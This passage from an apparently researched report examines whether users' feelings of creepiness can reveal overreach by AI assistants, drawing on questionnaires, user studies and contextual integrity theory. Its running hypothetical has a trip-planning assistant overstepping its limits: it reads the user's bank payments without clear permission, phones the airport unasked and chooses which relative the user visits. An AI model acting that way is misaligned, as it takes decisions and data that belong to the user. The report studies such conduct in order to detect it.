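Another option is to ask users whether the system's behavior was appropriate, rather than how it made them feel. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) reports that its researchers knew of no established scale for measuring whether people consider a use of information appropriate. They adapted eight statements from older questionnaires and added their own statement that the robot's disclosure was inappropriate. A person can agree with that statement while feeling calm, so it might help detect overreach among people who have grown used to a system.

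Each of these questionnaires would draw attention to a different part of the trip:

| Questionnaire | What people rate | What it could pick up on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale | A device at first sight | The app seems ill-intentioned |
| Voice-assistant scale | An assistant as a whole | The app collects too much data |
| Creepiness of Situation Scale | One episode | The user can't tell how the app set the budget |
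| Expectancy-violation statements | Behaviour in a conversation | The user did not expect a call to the airport |
| Intrusiveness statements | Behaviour during a task | The app chose which relative to visit |

### Wording and timing

The question should be about a single action, because the developer needs to know which action caused the trouble to train or correct a model. A score for the whole assistant doesn't show whether the user minded the bank reading, the phone call or the choice of relative. Some researchers already have people rate individual inferences that an AI system has drawn about them. However, the published evidence of a scale's reliability applies to its original wording, and may not apply to a version rewritten to ask about one action.

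Long questionnaires are also impractical for single actions. Ten statements about each of the 18 actions in Yan's scripted day would make 180 questions. Langer and König argue against using only one, because a single answer gives no way to check consistency and mixes unease with confusion. A standard formula shows how much reliability is at stake. If the average correlation between two statements is r, a scale of k equally good statements has a reliability of about

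kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Langer and König's first study, ten statements had a reliability of 0.90, which implies that one statement alone would have a reliability of about 0.47 and three would reach 0.73. Three well-chosen questions therefore provide much of the reliability of ten. A company with many users can ask just one question if it only wants averages, because if 200 people each answer it about the same kind of action, much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. A single question would still be a poor guide to what any particular user minded.

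When to ask depends on which reaction the developer wants to measure. Asking straight after the action catches surprise before it fades, but the user hasn't yet seen the consequences, and a pop-up after every action would itself be intrusive. Asking a week later can catch regret, if the user still remembers the action. The creepiness scales give little guidance on timing. Woźniak and colleagues and Phinnemore and colleagues both designed theirs for first impressions and did not test them over long use. Turner and colleagues noticed that robots seemed less creepy to evaluators who had met them before. A developer could ask a random sample of users straight away, then ask the same people about the same action a week later. Random selection matters because users who volunteer complaints may be unusual.

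The last choice is whether to use the word "creepy". None of the three creepiness scales uses it in its statements. Woźniak and colleagues note that it is hard to translate into many languages, whereas Langer and König's statements about queasiness and confusion had similar average scores in American and German samples. The word is also leading, because someone asked "Was that creepy?" may start to wonder whether it was, which would produce false alarms.

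Developers could separate the reactions that "creepy" combines by asking two plainer questions, "Did you expect the assistant to do this?" and "Would you rather it had left this alone?" A user might answer no to both about the phone call, which was unexpected but welcome. A user who has seen the assistant make such choices before might answer yes to both about the choice of relative. Only a yes to the second question points to possible overreach, so a developer who asked only about surprise would have flagged the phone call instead of the choice of relative.

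### Signals that need no question

Developers could avoid questionnaires by watching what users do. An interruption is the most direct signal, because it usually comes at the moment something goes wrong. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, assembled nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, for a competition in detecting robot errors. Two coders marked 414 times when the machine departed from its intended design, for example by talking over the user or failing to reply. They also marked 224 times when the user tried to interrupt and correct it. In the trip-planning task, they marked 96 departures and 46 attempts to correct the machine.

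The two sets only partly overlap, so these figures don't mean that users caught 54% of errors. Cao and colleagues report that users failed to react to some errors. The interruptions outside the overlap may be more useful for finding overreach, because the user objected even though the machine was working as designed. But people can interrupt only what they notice, and the trip assistant would read the bank account silently. Long-time Claude Code users also interrupt more often than new ones, so a rise in interruptions may reflect skill rather than unease.

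Undone actions are informative in a different range of cases. A user who cancels a lounge pass an hour after the assistant bought it probably didn't want it, though their plans may have changed. But nobody can undo a phone call or make an assistant un-read a private message, so this signal would miss most data overreach. Switching off a feature is stronger evidence of discomfort because the user gives up something useful, but it doesn't show what caused the discomfort. A user who withdraws access to their bank may be reacting to one budget, months of small annoyances or a news story. Leaving a feature on is weaker evidence that the user is comfortable with it. Woźniak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people willingly kept using technologies they found creepy.

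Faces might reveal a reaction that the user never acts on. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the competition, which used webcam recordings. In one task, 45 people watched videos of robots and humans, most of which showed a failure, and the software had to tell from their faces whether they were watching a failure or a normal scene. The organisers' model had a balanced accuracy of 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5. In the other task, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome, and the software had to tell whether they expected a good or bad outcome. The organisers' model scored 0.564 on a measure where guessing also gives 0.5.

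Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' baseline in at least one task. The baselines were barely better than chance, so beating them does not make a model accurate enough to use. The recordings also show bystanders reacting to obvious mishaps, such as a robot failing at a task. A user who reads an itinerary and feels slightly bothered about their sister may show no expression, and a frown at the screen could just as easily be about the price of the hotel.

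Watching faces is intrusive too. For the 2025 competition, Cao and colleagues protected participants' privacy by releasing numerical measurements of faces and speech instead of the recordings. The 2026 round supplied the raw video, but teams had to sign an agreement limiting its use. An assistant doesn't need video of its user to plan a trip, so turning on a camera to check for unease would be data overreach unless the user had agreed. Researchers have also looked at brain activity for reactions to errors, but a user would have to wear a headset much like the one that scored 35.1 for creepiness.

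## What makes an AI system feel creepy or intrusive

Discomfort reports are most useful for finding overreach if overreach is a common cause of discomfort. But people also feel uneasy about software that gets things wrong, looks odd or is new to them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence about chatbots. In the study, 18 regular ChatGPT users saw what a language model could work out about them from their past conversations.

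### Inferences from people's own conversations

In this study, an inference is a conclusion about a user that the user never stated. For example, someone might ask for help with a sick note, mention a recurring fever and add that they can still finish some work that night. A model could infer that they feel pressure to work while ill.

Participants uploaded their ChatGPT histories to a tool that read a selection of messages from up to 100 recent conversations. It extracted facts and then drew about 411 inferences per person. After browsing these for about 15 minutes, each participant chose six that stood out, one from each of six categories such as relationships, interests and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it had scored as most sensitive in each category. One participant had one inference too few, so the final set had 215 inferences.

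For each inference, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements. These included that they were comfortable with the system making the inference, that they had not expected it, and that it felt like a violation of their personal boundaries. Monteiro and colleagues call the last of these intrusiveness.

Average comfort was high, at about 4 out of 5. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as much more interested (4.33) than upset (1.67). But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2, and the ratings varied widely between groups of inferences:

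| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Low on both | 82 | 4.82 |

The remaining 98 inferences fell between these groups. The middle row shows a problem with detecting overreach from discomfort, because participants felt fairly neutral on average about inferences they had expected, even though they said these violated their boundaries. That average comes from only 12 inferences, so it could easily be off by a good deal.

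Monteiro and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how comfort changes with surprise when intrusiveness stays the same, and with intrusiveness when surprise stays the same. The regression allowed for some people being generally more comfortable than others. Each extra point of surprise predicted that the odds of a higher comfort rating would fall to about a quarter of what they were, and each extra point of intrusiveness predicted a fall to about a fifth. If a participant had an 80% chance of giving a comfort rating of 4 or 5, one more point of surprise would reduce it to about 49%, one more point of intrusiveness to 44%, and one more point of both to 16%.

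The result for surprise is more useful to a developer than the result for intrusiveness, because "this violates my boundaries" and "I am not comfortable with this" are almost the same complaint. When an inference was surprising as well as intrusive, people objected less to what the system knew and more to how it could have known, a concern that 15 of the 18 raised. One woman reacted to an inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she had not realised that her earlier conversations revealed it. The user whose trip budget matches their bank balance almost to the dollar is in a similar position.

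### Wrong, or right and unwelcome

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these (14%) were not worth the system knowing. Monteiro and colleagues call these 23 "oversteps". They are a different set from the 23 intrusive and surprising inferences. Oversteps are the closest thing in the study to data overreach.

In interviews, participants gave three main reasons for considering an accurate inference an overstep. Twelve said the inference fell outside what they used ChatGPT for. One of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the information, including a woman who accepted an inference about how she makes plans but had no idea why it "would want to know that". Five said the subject was too sensitive.

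Only some of the 23 oversteps made people uncomfortable. Participants gave a comfort rating of 1 or 2 to just 15 accurate inferences, so even if all 15 were oversteps, at least eight oversteps did not receive a rating that low.

Another 22 uncomfortable inferences were wrong about the person. In one case, the tool attached someone else's name to the participant, and in another it treated a single request as a lasting habit. In total, participants considered 37 uncomfortable inferences clearly right or clearly wrong, and 59% of those were wrong. A developer who treated all 37 as overreach would probably have been mistaken more often than not.

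The gap is wider when measured as a share of each type of inference. Participants rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate, so roughly 65% of the inaccurate ones made them uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones.

Error and overreach can overlap. One participant pasted in a job description while applying for a position, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. The conclusion was false, but the participant might also have objected to the tool mining a job application for personal facts. Discomfort with an accurate inference doesn't necessarily mean overreach, though. One woman felt uncomfortable because an inference about persevering under strain reminded her of a hard time.

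A developer could separate many of these cases by asking "Is this true about you?" alongside the question about discomfort. The answer also affects what to do next, because some participants wanted the system to correct or delete what it got wrong, while others were content for it to keep an accurate inference if it restricted who could use it.

Participants also tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found useful. The rank correlation between comfort and usefulness was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One participant said that if the system saved her time, she could put aside "being a little creeped out that it remembers". If people generally think this way, discomfort reports have some of the same weakness as approval ratings, because people object less to intrusion from a helpful assistant. But usefulness may also make an inference more acceptable, since it gives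 the system a reason to draw it. Errors probably explain part of the correlation too, because a false inference is usually neither useful nor comfortable.

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Several people reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. The low figure for outside tools is relevant to assistants that send emails and make purchases, but it is hard to interpret because about half of the participants didn't distinguish these tools from advertisers, and one asked during the survey what the term meant.

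The study is small, and its participants were younger and more familiar with AI than most people. The 37 uncomfortable inferences are too few to estimate the proportion of errors precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 59% runs from about 43% to 74%, even if the inferences are treated as independent, which they are not. The proportion also depends on the tool, since a tool that made fewer mistakes would cause less discomfort of this kind. The inferences were not a random sample either, because participants picked half of them for standing out and the tool picked the other half for being sensitive.

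The researchers also pointed these inferences out to people. ChatGPT may never have made them, and nobody had acted on them. Someone who reads "you may be socially isolated" in a study might react quite differently if an assistant cancelled their solo holiday because of that inference.

### Unexpected uses of data

Research on phone apps found an even closer link between discomfort and surprise. Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012), in *Expectation and Purpose*, surveyed 179 Android users about the 100 most downloaded apps of the time. The survey covered 134 combinations of an app and a type of sensitive data it used. The data types were the phone's unique ID, the contact list, GPS location and mobile network location.

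About 20 people per combination said whether they would expect the app to use the data and rated their comfort with it from −2 (very uncomfortable) to +2 (very comfortable). Only 5% expected an app called Brightest Flashlight to use their network location, and average comfort with this was −1.25. Across combinations, the percentage of people who expected the use had a correlation of 0.91 with average comfort. Averaging removes much of the difference between individuals, so surprise would be a weaker guide to how any one person felt.

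One participant loved a flashlight app but was thinking of deleting it after learning that it used their location. A developer would most want to collect this kind of report, because it comes from a satisfied user and concerns a specific action. But the participant could object only because the researchers had told them about the location use. People who had used an app before were no better at predicting what data it used than people who hadn't, so using an app for longer doesn't seem to expose this kind of overreach.

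Lin and colleagues told one group why each app used the data and gave another group no reason. Average comfort with a dictionary app using network location was −0.83 among people given no reason and 0.80 among those told that the app used location only to show which words others nearby were looking up. Most people given no reason had guessed that the purpose was advertising. Their discomfort was reasonable given what they knew, but largely a false alarm.

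An explanation can also reduce discomfort when the purpose is less welcome. People were least comfortable with apps using their data for advertising or market research, and 42 of the 56 apps that used the phone's ID did so at least partly for these purposes. Yet average comfort with apps using the ID was −0.10 when people weren't told the reason and 0.47 when they were. Apparently many people found an unexplained use worse than a commercial one.

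### Adverts that follow people around

Some people feel uneasy when they notice signs that someone has been watching them. In *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*, Ur, Leon and colleagues (2012) interviewed 48 people in Pittsburgh, none of whom had a degree or job in computing, about online behavioural advertising. In this kind of advertising, companies track the websites people visit to choose which adverts to show them.

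Many participants liked adverts tailored to their interests but disliked the tracking behind them. Of the 48, 31 said such adverts were useful and 41 raised privacy concerns, so at least 24 did both. One called the practice "creepy but clever". If these people had rated only the adverts, many of their objections would never have come up. However, the interviewers had shown them a seven-minute video about tracking and then asked whether the practice had any negative aspects. Without that prompting, far fewer than 41 might have complained.

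One woman searched for furniture, then saw adverts for furniture and wondered how the companies knew. Another participant said, "Following me around, that turns me off." Her description is fairly accurate, since the companies recorded people's movements from site to site, usually without people noticing. The feeling of being followed therefore seems a better sign of data overreach than general unease about a product.

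Participants also feared data collection that wasn't happening, and generally assumed that advertisers collected more data than they really did. More than half (26) thought that cookies, the small files that companies use to recognise a browser, could collect their name and address. Five participants worried that companies would draw the wrong conclusions about them, including a woman who investigated sexual homicides for her job and started receiving explicit adverts after her searches.

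Reputation also affected the answers. Participants said whether they would let each of seven companies track their browsing to tailor adverts. Thirty-seven would allow Google to do it, many because they liked and trusted its other products. Very few would allow three advertising companies that most of them had never heard of. Ur and colleagues had first asked whether people knew each company, which may have made unfamiliar names seem more suspicious. But the result suggests that a trusted assistant could receive fewer discomfort reports than an unknown one for the same conduct.

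### Unrequested help and small talk

An assistant can also feel intrusive when it offers help people didn't ask for. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu et al., 2026) draws on earlier research to explain why. The assistant may interrupt at a bad time, take too much initiative or communicate in a style the user dislikes. After enough bad experiences, people ignore the suggestions or turn the feature off.

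Xuan and colleagues give examples of preferences an assistant would have to learn. One user wants to hear about deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays, and another wants the assistant to ask before spending more than $50. Both users might call the assistant intrusive if it ignored these preferences, but mentioning a parcel at noon is bad timing, while spending $80 without asking is action overreach.

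Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant to learn such preferences, using conversations with 1,000 simulated people, and then let it adapt to individual users from simple feedback. In a study with 30 real people, participants reported more trust and comfort over several sessions as the assistant adapted. But it was learning about timing, tone and initiative at the same time, so the rise in comfort could mean that it had stopped overstepping or only that it had become less annoying.

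Unrequested conversation can have a similar effect. Dharmaputri and colleagues tested an AI representative that made small talk about the flu for six turns before asking what the customer needed. The small talk included advice about avoiding sick people and a question about whether the customer had booked a flu shot. In their first experiment, average satisfaction was 4.91 out of 7 with the small talk and 5.79 without it. In another, participants could give the representative up to ten points, which they believed were worth 20 cents each. They gave an average of 5.40 points after small talk and 6.03 without it.

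Dharmaputri and colleagues attribute these results to unexpected small talk making the conversation awkward, which made people less satisfied. It also mattered whether the small talk was relevant to the purchase, as when a coffee-machine shop asks customers how they like their coffee. In an experiment with 403 people, satisfaction averaged 4.92 when the small talk was relevant and 3.69 when it wasn't, while awkwardness averaged 2.88 and 4.05, respectively.

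Relevance to the task also helps distinguish useful initiative from overreach, so awkwardness might help detect some actions unrelated to what the user wanted. But the small talk was harmless, and customers who really needed to find a parcel might have been more impatient with it than people reading a script.

### What children find creepy

Children's reactions show how easily appearance can mislead people. In *Laughing is Scary, but Farting is Cute*, Yip, Sobel and colleagues (2019) ran four design sessions with 11 children aged 7 to 11, and later interviewed eight of them. The children built their own creepy technologies out of craft materials and judged other technologies by standing along a line between "creepy" and "not creepy".

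Yip and colleagues identified five properties that the children found creepy: deception, lack of control, unpredictability, mimicry and an ominous appearance. Deception and lack of control are closest to overreach. The children objected to the idea of a robot vacuum cleaner calling them in a parent's voice, because they might think it really was their parent. When asked to design something trustworthy, two boys made a rubbish bin that scanned people's faces, told them each time that it had deleted the data, and had a button for deleting it by hand. The children accepted some monitoring. They were comfortable with a water bottle that reported to their parents how much they drank, as long as it was open about doing so.

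The other properties have less to do with overreach. Pepper, a humanoid robot, worried the children because it was tall, had no legs, and had eyes like cameras. They found laughter from a machine sinister, especially at night, but didn't mind flatulence because it didn't seem to have a motive. One boy asked a voice assistant whether it would kill him in his sleep and was unhappy when it said it couldn't answer. The assistant hadn't overstepped, but it had failed to understand a question that mattered to him.

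A cute appearance made a device seem less creepy to children. Almost all the children wanted a Woobo, a cuddly robot with a microphone, an internet connection and a messaging app, and none raised concerns about what it might record. They rarely thought about what a device did out of sight, even when the researchers asked leading questions about data collection. Some also assumed that phones and tablets were safe because their parents used them.

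The children knew each other well and had spent one to four years designing technology with the researchers, so their answers can't show how common these reactions are. Adults know more about data collection, but they can't see it happening either. A friendly voice might reassure them too.

### Which triggers point to overreach

*Understanding #CreepyTech* (Ramirez Gomez, Fuentes and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often people publicly complain about each trigger. It analysed 827 tweets from 2009 to 2020 that called a particular technology creepy and explained why. About 38% complained about surveillance, location tracking, or the collection and use of personal data. Another 8% were about appearance, and 7% about behaviour that didn't match expectations, including bugs.

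Data therefore came up far more often than mistakes, unlike in Monteiro and colleagues' study. This is probably because the Twitter users chose what to post about and were often reacting to a type of product, such as robots or facial recognition, whereas the ChatGPT users were checking specific claims about themselves, which made errors easy to spot. Reports about individual actions by an assistant would probably look more like the ChatGPT users' complaints. A complaint about surveillance doesn't show that anyone broke a norm, and 5% of the tweets were about what a technology might do in the future.

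The table sorts the triggers by what they are most likely to indicate, with a question that could help a developer check.

| Trigger | Most likely to indicate | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate inference that the user thinks is none of the system's business | Data overreach | Did the task need this information? |
| A feeling of being followed | Data overreach | What did the system record, and who received it? |
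| Too much initiative | Action overreach | Did the user ask for this, or did the task require it? |
| Deception or lack of control | Overreach of any kind | Could the user have known about this and stopped it? |
| Surprise at the use of data | Data overreach or a lack of explanation | Does the user still object after learning the purpose? |
| A false inference | Error | Is it true about the user? |
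| Bad timing or irrelevant small talk | Poor design | Would the user have welcomed it at another time? |
| Odd looks, a human-like voice or strange laughter | Appearance | Would a plainer system doing the same thing bother them? |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Novelty | Does the user object to the conduct or only find it strange? |

A trigger in the lower half of the table doesn't rule out overreach. A robot with an ominous face may also be recording people, and an assistant may draw a false inference from messages it had no reason to read.

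The triggers cover some kinds of overreach much better than others. In the trip example, a user could be surprised that the assistant had looked at their bank account, or feel that it had taken too much initiative by phoning the airport. The assistant's choice of relative might not set off any of the triggers or register on a creepiness scale. Most research on creepiness is about what systems know, how they look and how they behave, and very little is about systems that make personal decisions for people.

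## Telling a broken norm from unfamiliarity

Two users might both report that the assistant's trip budget felt creepy. One thinks the assistant should not have looked at their bank account. The other linked the account for this purpose but has never seen software work out a budget. The two reports look the same, so a developer needs a standard for judging the assistant's conduct that doesn't depend on users' feelings. For personal information, the best-developed candidate is contextual integrity.

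### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum devised the theory of contextual integrity to deal with surveillance in public, which earlier accounts of privacy handled poorly. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that anyone who gathers or shares information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to. Patients tell doctors their symptoms, for example, but would object if the doctor told their employer.

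Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information with five parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | In the trip example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person the information is about | The user |
| Sender | Whoever passes it on | The bank |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | The assistant and the company that runs it |
| Information type | What the information is about | Payments and balance |
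| Transmission principle | The condition on which it flows | The consent the user gave when linking the account |

A change in any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Street cameras, for example, change the transmission principle from reciprocal to one-way, because people can see the passers-by who look at them but can't see who is watching through a camera. The principle changes even though the information is the same, as people who defend the cameras sometimes argue when they say that passers-by could see it anyway.

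Norms shape what people expect, so people commonly react with surprise, shame or anger when someone breaks one. This is the main theoretical reason to think that discomfort could reveal overreach. Nissenbaum overstates the link in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. In extracts put online by the research-network consortium Internet2, she writes that discomfort with information systems "invariably can be traced" to broken norms about information. If that were true, every report of discomfort about data would correctly identify overreach, but the ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were often uneasy about inferences that were wrong.

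Nissenbaum calls a broken norm a *prima facie* violation, meaning that it counts against the new practice unless someone can show that the practice is morally better than the old one. She favours settled norms by default because they usually represent a compromise between many people's interests. If nothing could override this default, the theory would condemn every innovation.

To decide whether a new practice overcomes it, an evaluator considers who gains and loses, what the practice does to values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the context. The last is the most distinctive. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same purpose can also count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors have to report certain infectious diseases to public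 health officials.

Sometimes no norm covers an information flow. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* calls this a *lacuna*, distinct from a flow that conforms to a norm or breaches one. A lacuna requires the same evaluation as a breach. Assistants with access to someone's bank, email and phone will create many lacunas, because few people have had a helper with access to all three. Users' unease in these cases may be a reaction to novelty, but that doesn't make the assistant's conduct acceptable.

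### Following up a discomfort report

To apply the theory, a developer can first establish what information the assistant used, whom it was about, where it came from, who received it, for what purpose and on what terms. Most of the answers should come from the assistant's logs, since the user may not know them.

Purpose is not one of the five parameters. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add the use of the information as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) instead treats purpose as part of the transmission principle. An assistant's developer has to include purpose somewhere, because an assistant that already has access to the bank account can use the same data for many purposes.

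The second step is to change one element at a time and ask whether the user would still object.

| Change to the bank reading | What the user may have minded, if the objection disappears |
|---|---|
| The assistant sees the balance but not individual payments | The type of information |
| The calculation stays on the user's phone | The company receiving the data |
| The account is the user's own, not one shared with a partner | Exposing the partner |
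| The assistant uses the data to warn about an overdraft | The purpose |
| The assistant asks first | The terms |
| A note explains where the figure came from | Not knowing what happened |
| The assistant has done this for a year | Unfamiliarity |

The last two changes don't alter the flow of information. If either removes the user's objection, the discomfort probably came from confusion or novelty. That doesn't prove the conduct was acceptable, because people can get used to real intrusions, and the company that writes the explanation has an interest in making it reassuring. The third step is therefore to compare the flow with the norm, whatever the user answered.

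Users are unlikely to answer seven follow-up questions about a budget, but a company could ask each of many users one or two. Changing one element at a time keeps the number of versions small. Six elements with three options each make 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but only 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 versions differ from the original in at most one element. However, the developer can miss changes that matter only in combination. Suppose the assistant originally read every payment without asking. A user might still object if it asked first, or if it read only the balance without asking, but accept it reading only the balance after asking. A developer who tested each change alone might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

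Past decisions can also replace some of the questions. In an example from Flemings and colleagues, a user who let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. Their program applies a past decision when it logically settles the new case, and otherwise asks the user. Its error in recognising requests the user would approve was up to 40.6% lower than that of a language model that was shown the user's past decisions and left to judge.

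### Three versions of the bank reading

Suppose first that the user linked the account so that the assistant could warn them about overdrafts. Using it to budget for a holiday departs from the terms on which the user gave access, so it is a violation unless it can be justified. Producing a good budget doesn't justify it, because the assistant could have asked the user for a figure, which would have taken a few seconds and exposed nothing.

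In the second version, the user told the assistant in March to check the account whenever they planned something expensive. By July they have forgotten, and the budget makes them uneasy enough to report it. The assistant used the information for the purpose and on the terms the user had set, so it broke no norm and the report is a false alarm. The user can still withdraw the instruction, and the assistant should then stop, but the developer should record a change of preference, not overreach. A reminder in the itinerary of the March instruction might have prevented the report.

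No clear norm covers the third version. The user linked all their accounts when they installed the assistant and gave it general permission to help. Human comparisons conflict, since a travel agent asks for a budget without seeing a bank statement, while a spouse planning the same trip may know exactly what is in the account. Nissenbaum argues that an evaluator doesn't need a precedent and can consider interests, values and purposes directly. An affordable trip is in the user's interest, but a list of payments may reveal that they have paid a clinic or a divorce lawyer. The purpose is to plan a trip the user wants and can afford, and the balance alone provides much of the information needed for that. Reading the balance is therefore much easier to defend than reading through the payments.

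The assistant may also infer things that appear nowhere in the account. Nissenbaum asks whether a norm that covers some data also covers what someone can infer from it. A user who is happy to let the assistant see their pharmacy payments has not necessarily agreed to let it infer that they are pregnant.

In the first and third versions, someone has to decide what the norm is and whether the new practice is better. The developer's own staff would not be neutral, because the company has a stake in the answer. *Trojan Horse*, a critique of contextual integrity as a legal rule, predicts that even neutral judges applying the rule would generally favour companies.

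The company also cannot easily hand the job to a language model. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) asked models to label the documents of an imaginary clinic. The models put 78% to 86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, but some reproduced the list of who could see each document for as few as 23% of them. On 214 information flows from court cases about American health privacy law, the best model was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe a document but should not decide who receives it, and that an accountable person or body should write the policy.

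### Measuring norms with vignettes

Researchers can find out what people consider appropriate without waiting for anyone to feel uneasy. In a *factorial vignette survey*, respondents rate short descriptions of situations, and the researchers systematically vary the details. If vignettes with an advertiser as the recipient score lower on average than otherwise similar ones with a doctor, the recipient explains the difference.

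In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) asked 569 people to rate how well such vignettes met their privacy expectations. The vignettes varied who received the data and how the recipient used it, and ratings of supposedly sensitive information depended heavily on both. This suggests that a developer can't settle the bank case by declaring financial data off limits, because people judge the whole flow of information.

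A computer can generate the vignettes, so the method works on a large scale. In a survey about mobile phones, Martin had 1,915 people rate about 40 vignettes each, for a total of 77,480. Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, had 1,731 American adults judge 3,840 flows of information from devices such as door locks and sleep monitors. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. Participants found flows more acceptable when the owner had consented, and less acceptable when the information was used for advertising or stored indefinitely. A developer could afford to run a similar survey before giving an assistant access to a new type of account.

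The wording of the question also matters. "Did this meet your expectations?" can mean "Did you predict this?" or "Do you think you were entitled to better?" A cynical user might fully expect a company to sell their data and still think it wrong. Some vignette surveys ask about feelings. In *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton asked Facebook users how comfortable they were and found that the answer depended partly on whether people knew about the data collection. A developer who wants to check discomfort reports should ask whether the flow is acceptable, preferably to people who haven't just experienced it.

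Even when people are asked how acceptable a use of AI is, their answers partly reflect how unfamiliar it is. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked any of five qualities that applied to each (risky, creates benefit, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an assistant.

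The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, even though the researchers left each use out of the calculation when predicting it. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. For the 40 personal uses in the survey, the fitted formula was

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72B − 1.04R − 1.16D − 1.59U − 0.11A

Each letter is the share of people who ticked benefit, risk, dishonesty, unnaturalness or reduced accountability. Suppose the assistant reads the bank account to set a budget, and 70% of people see a benefit, 50% a risk, 20% dishonesty, 30% something unnatural and 20% reduced accountability. The predicted rating is 4.55, slightly on the acceptable side of the midpoint of 4. If the assistant hid what it had done and 70% called it dishonest, the rating would fall to 3.97. If the assistant was instead open about it and 70% found it unnatural, the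 rating would fall about as far, to 3.92.

Acceptability surveys can therefore produce the same kind of false alarms as discomfort reports. A developer could reduce them by asking separately about qualities such as dishonesty and unnaturalness, and giving dishonesty more weight. People who disagreed about whether a use was acceptable still tended to agree on which uses were more dishonest (a correlation of 0.59 across uses), though they agreed much less on which were more beneficial (0.20).

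The 91.4% figure also overstates how well the method works, because someone may tick "risky" and "dishonest" just because they dislike a use. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is substantial but leaves more than half unexplained.

### Norms for actions and decisions

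Contextual integrity covers only flows of information, and an assistant can overreach without any improper flow. When the assistant phones the airport, it may pass on the user's name and flight number, which the airline already has, but the user may never have authorised the call. Similarly, the user may have told the assistant all about their aunt and sister, so all the information in the itinerary could have reached it properly, but the assistant would still have made a choice that belonged to the user.

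Nissenbaum's broader account of social life can include these cases. In the extracts from her book, norms about information are only some of the norms of a context, and others set out the duties and privileges of a role. A personal secretary may usually phone an airport but may not spend the employer's money without permission, and a travel agent may recommend a hotel but not decide which relative a client should see. The developer has to work out which role the assistant occupies, and there may be no agreed answer yet.

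In Thornton and colleagues' system, a doctor can open a patient's chart only if the doctor has the right role and an authority has assigned them that patient. Likewise, an assistant with general permission to make calls might still need a task that requires one.

Changing one element at a time also works here. For the choice of relative, a developer could ask the user to imagine that the assistant had listed both the aunt and the sister and let the user decide. If the objection disappears, the user minded losing the decision. If the user would have been just as unhappy after telling the assistant "you choose", they probably just didn't want to see their aunt. For the phone call, the developer could ask the user to imagine that the assistant had asked first, that it had only looked up the flight online, or that the user had asked it to make sure the flight was on time.

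There is less survey evidence about these norms than about information, and it isn't reassuring. Of the 100 items in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people thought justifying personal decisions by citing an AI's advice reduced accountability the most. Yet reduced accountability had almost no effect on the acceptability of personal uses (a coefficient of −0.11, compared with −0.99 in organisations). People may recognise that an AI has taken over part of a private decision and not mind much. If so, surveys might understate influence overreach nearly as much as approval ratings do.

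### Is creepiness evidence of anything?

Privacy scholars have argued for years about how much weight to give discomfort. *A Theory of Creepy* (2014), by Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky, gives it modest weight. In the passage that Language Log's *COVID-1984* quotes, they write that people once knew not to peer through a neighbour's open window or hire a detective to investigate a casual date. Now anyone can look up a nanny's driving record, which may seem responsible. It is less clear whether looking up the other parents in the car pool is too. They say that people in privacy policy use "creepy" for cases where social values and technical abilities don't match.

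On this account, creepiness indicates an unsettled norm, not necessarily a broken one. It would help a developer find gaps in social norms, but someone would still have to evaluate them. Tene and Polonetsky also warn that these intuitions are highly subjective and that businesses struggle to turn them into policy, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *A Theory of Creepy*.

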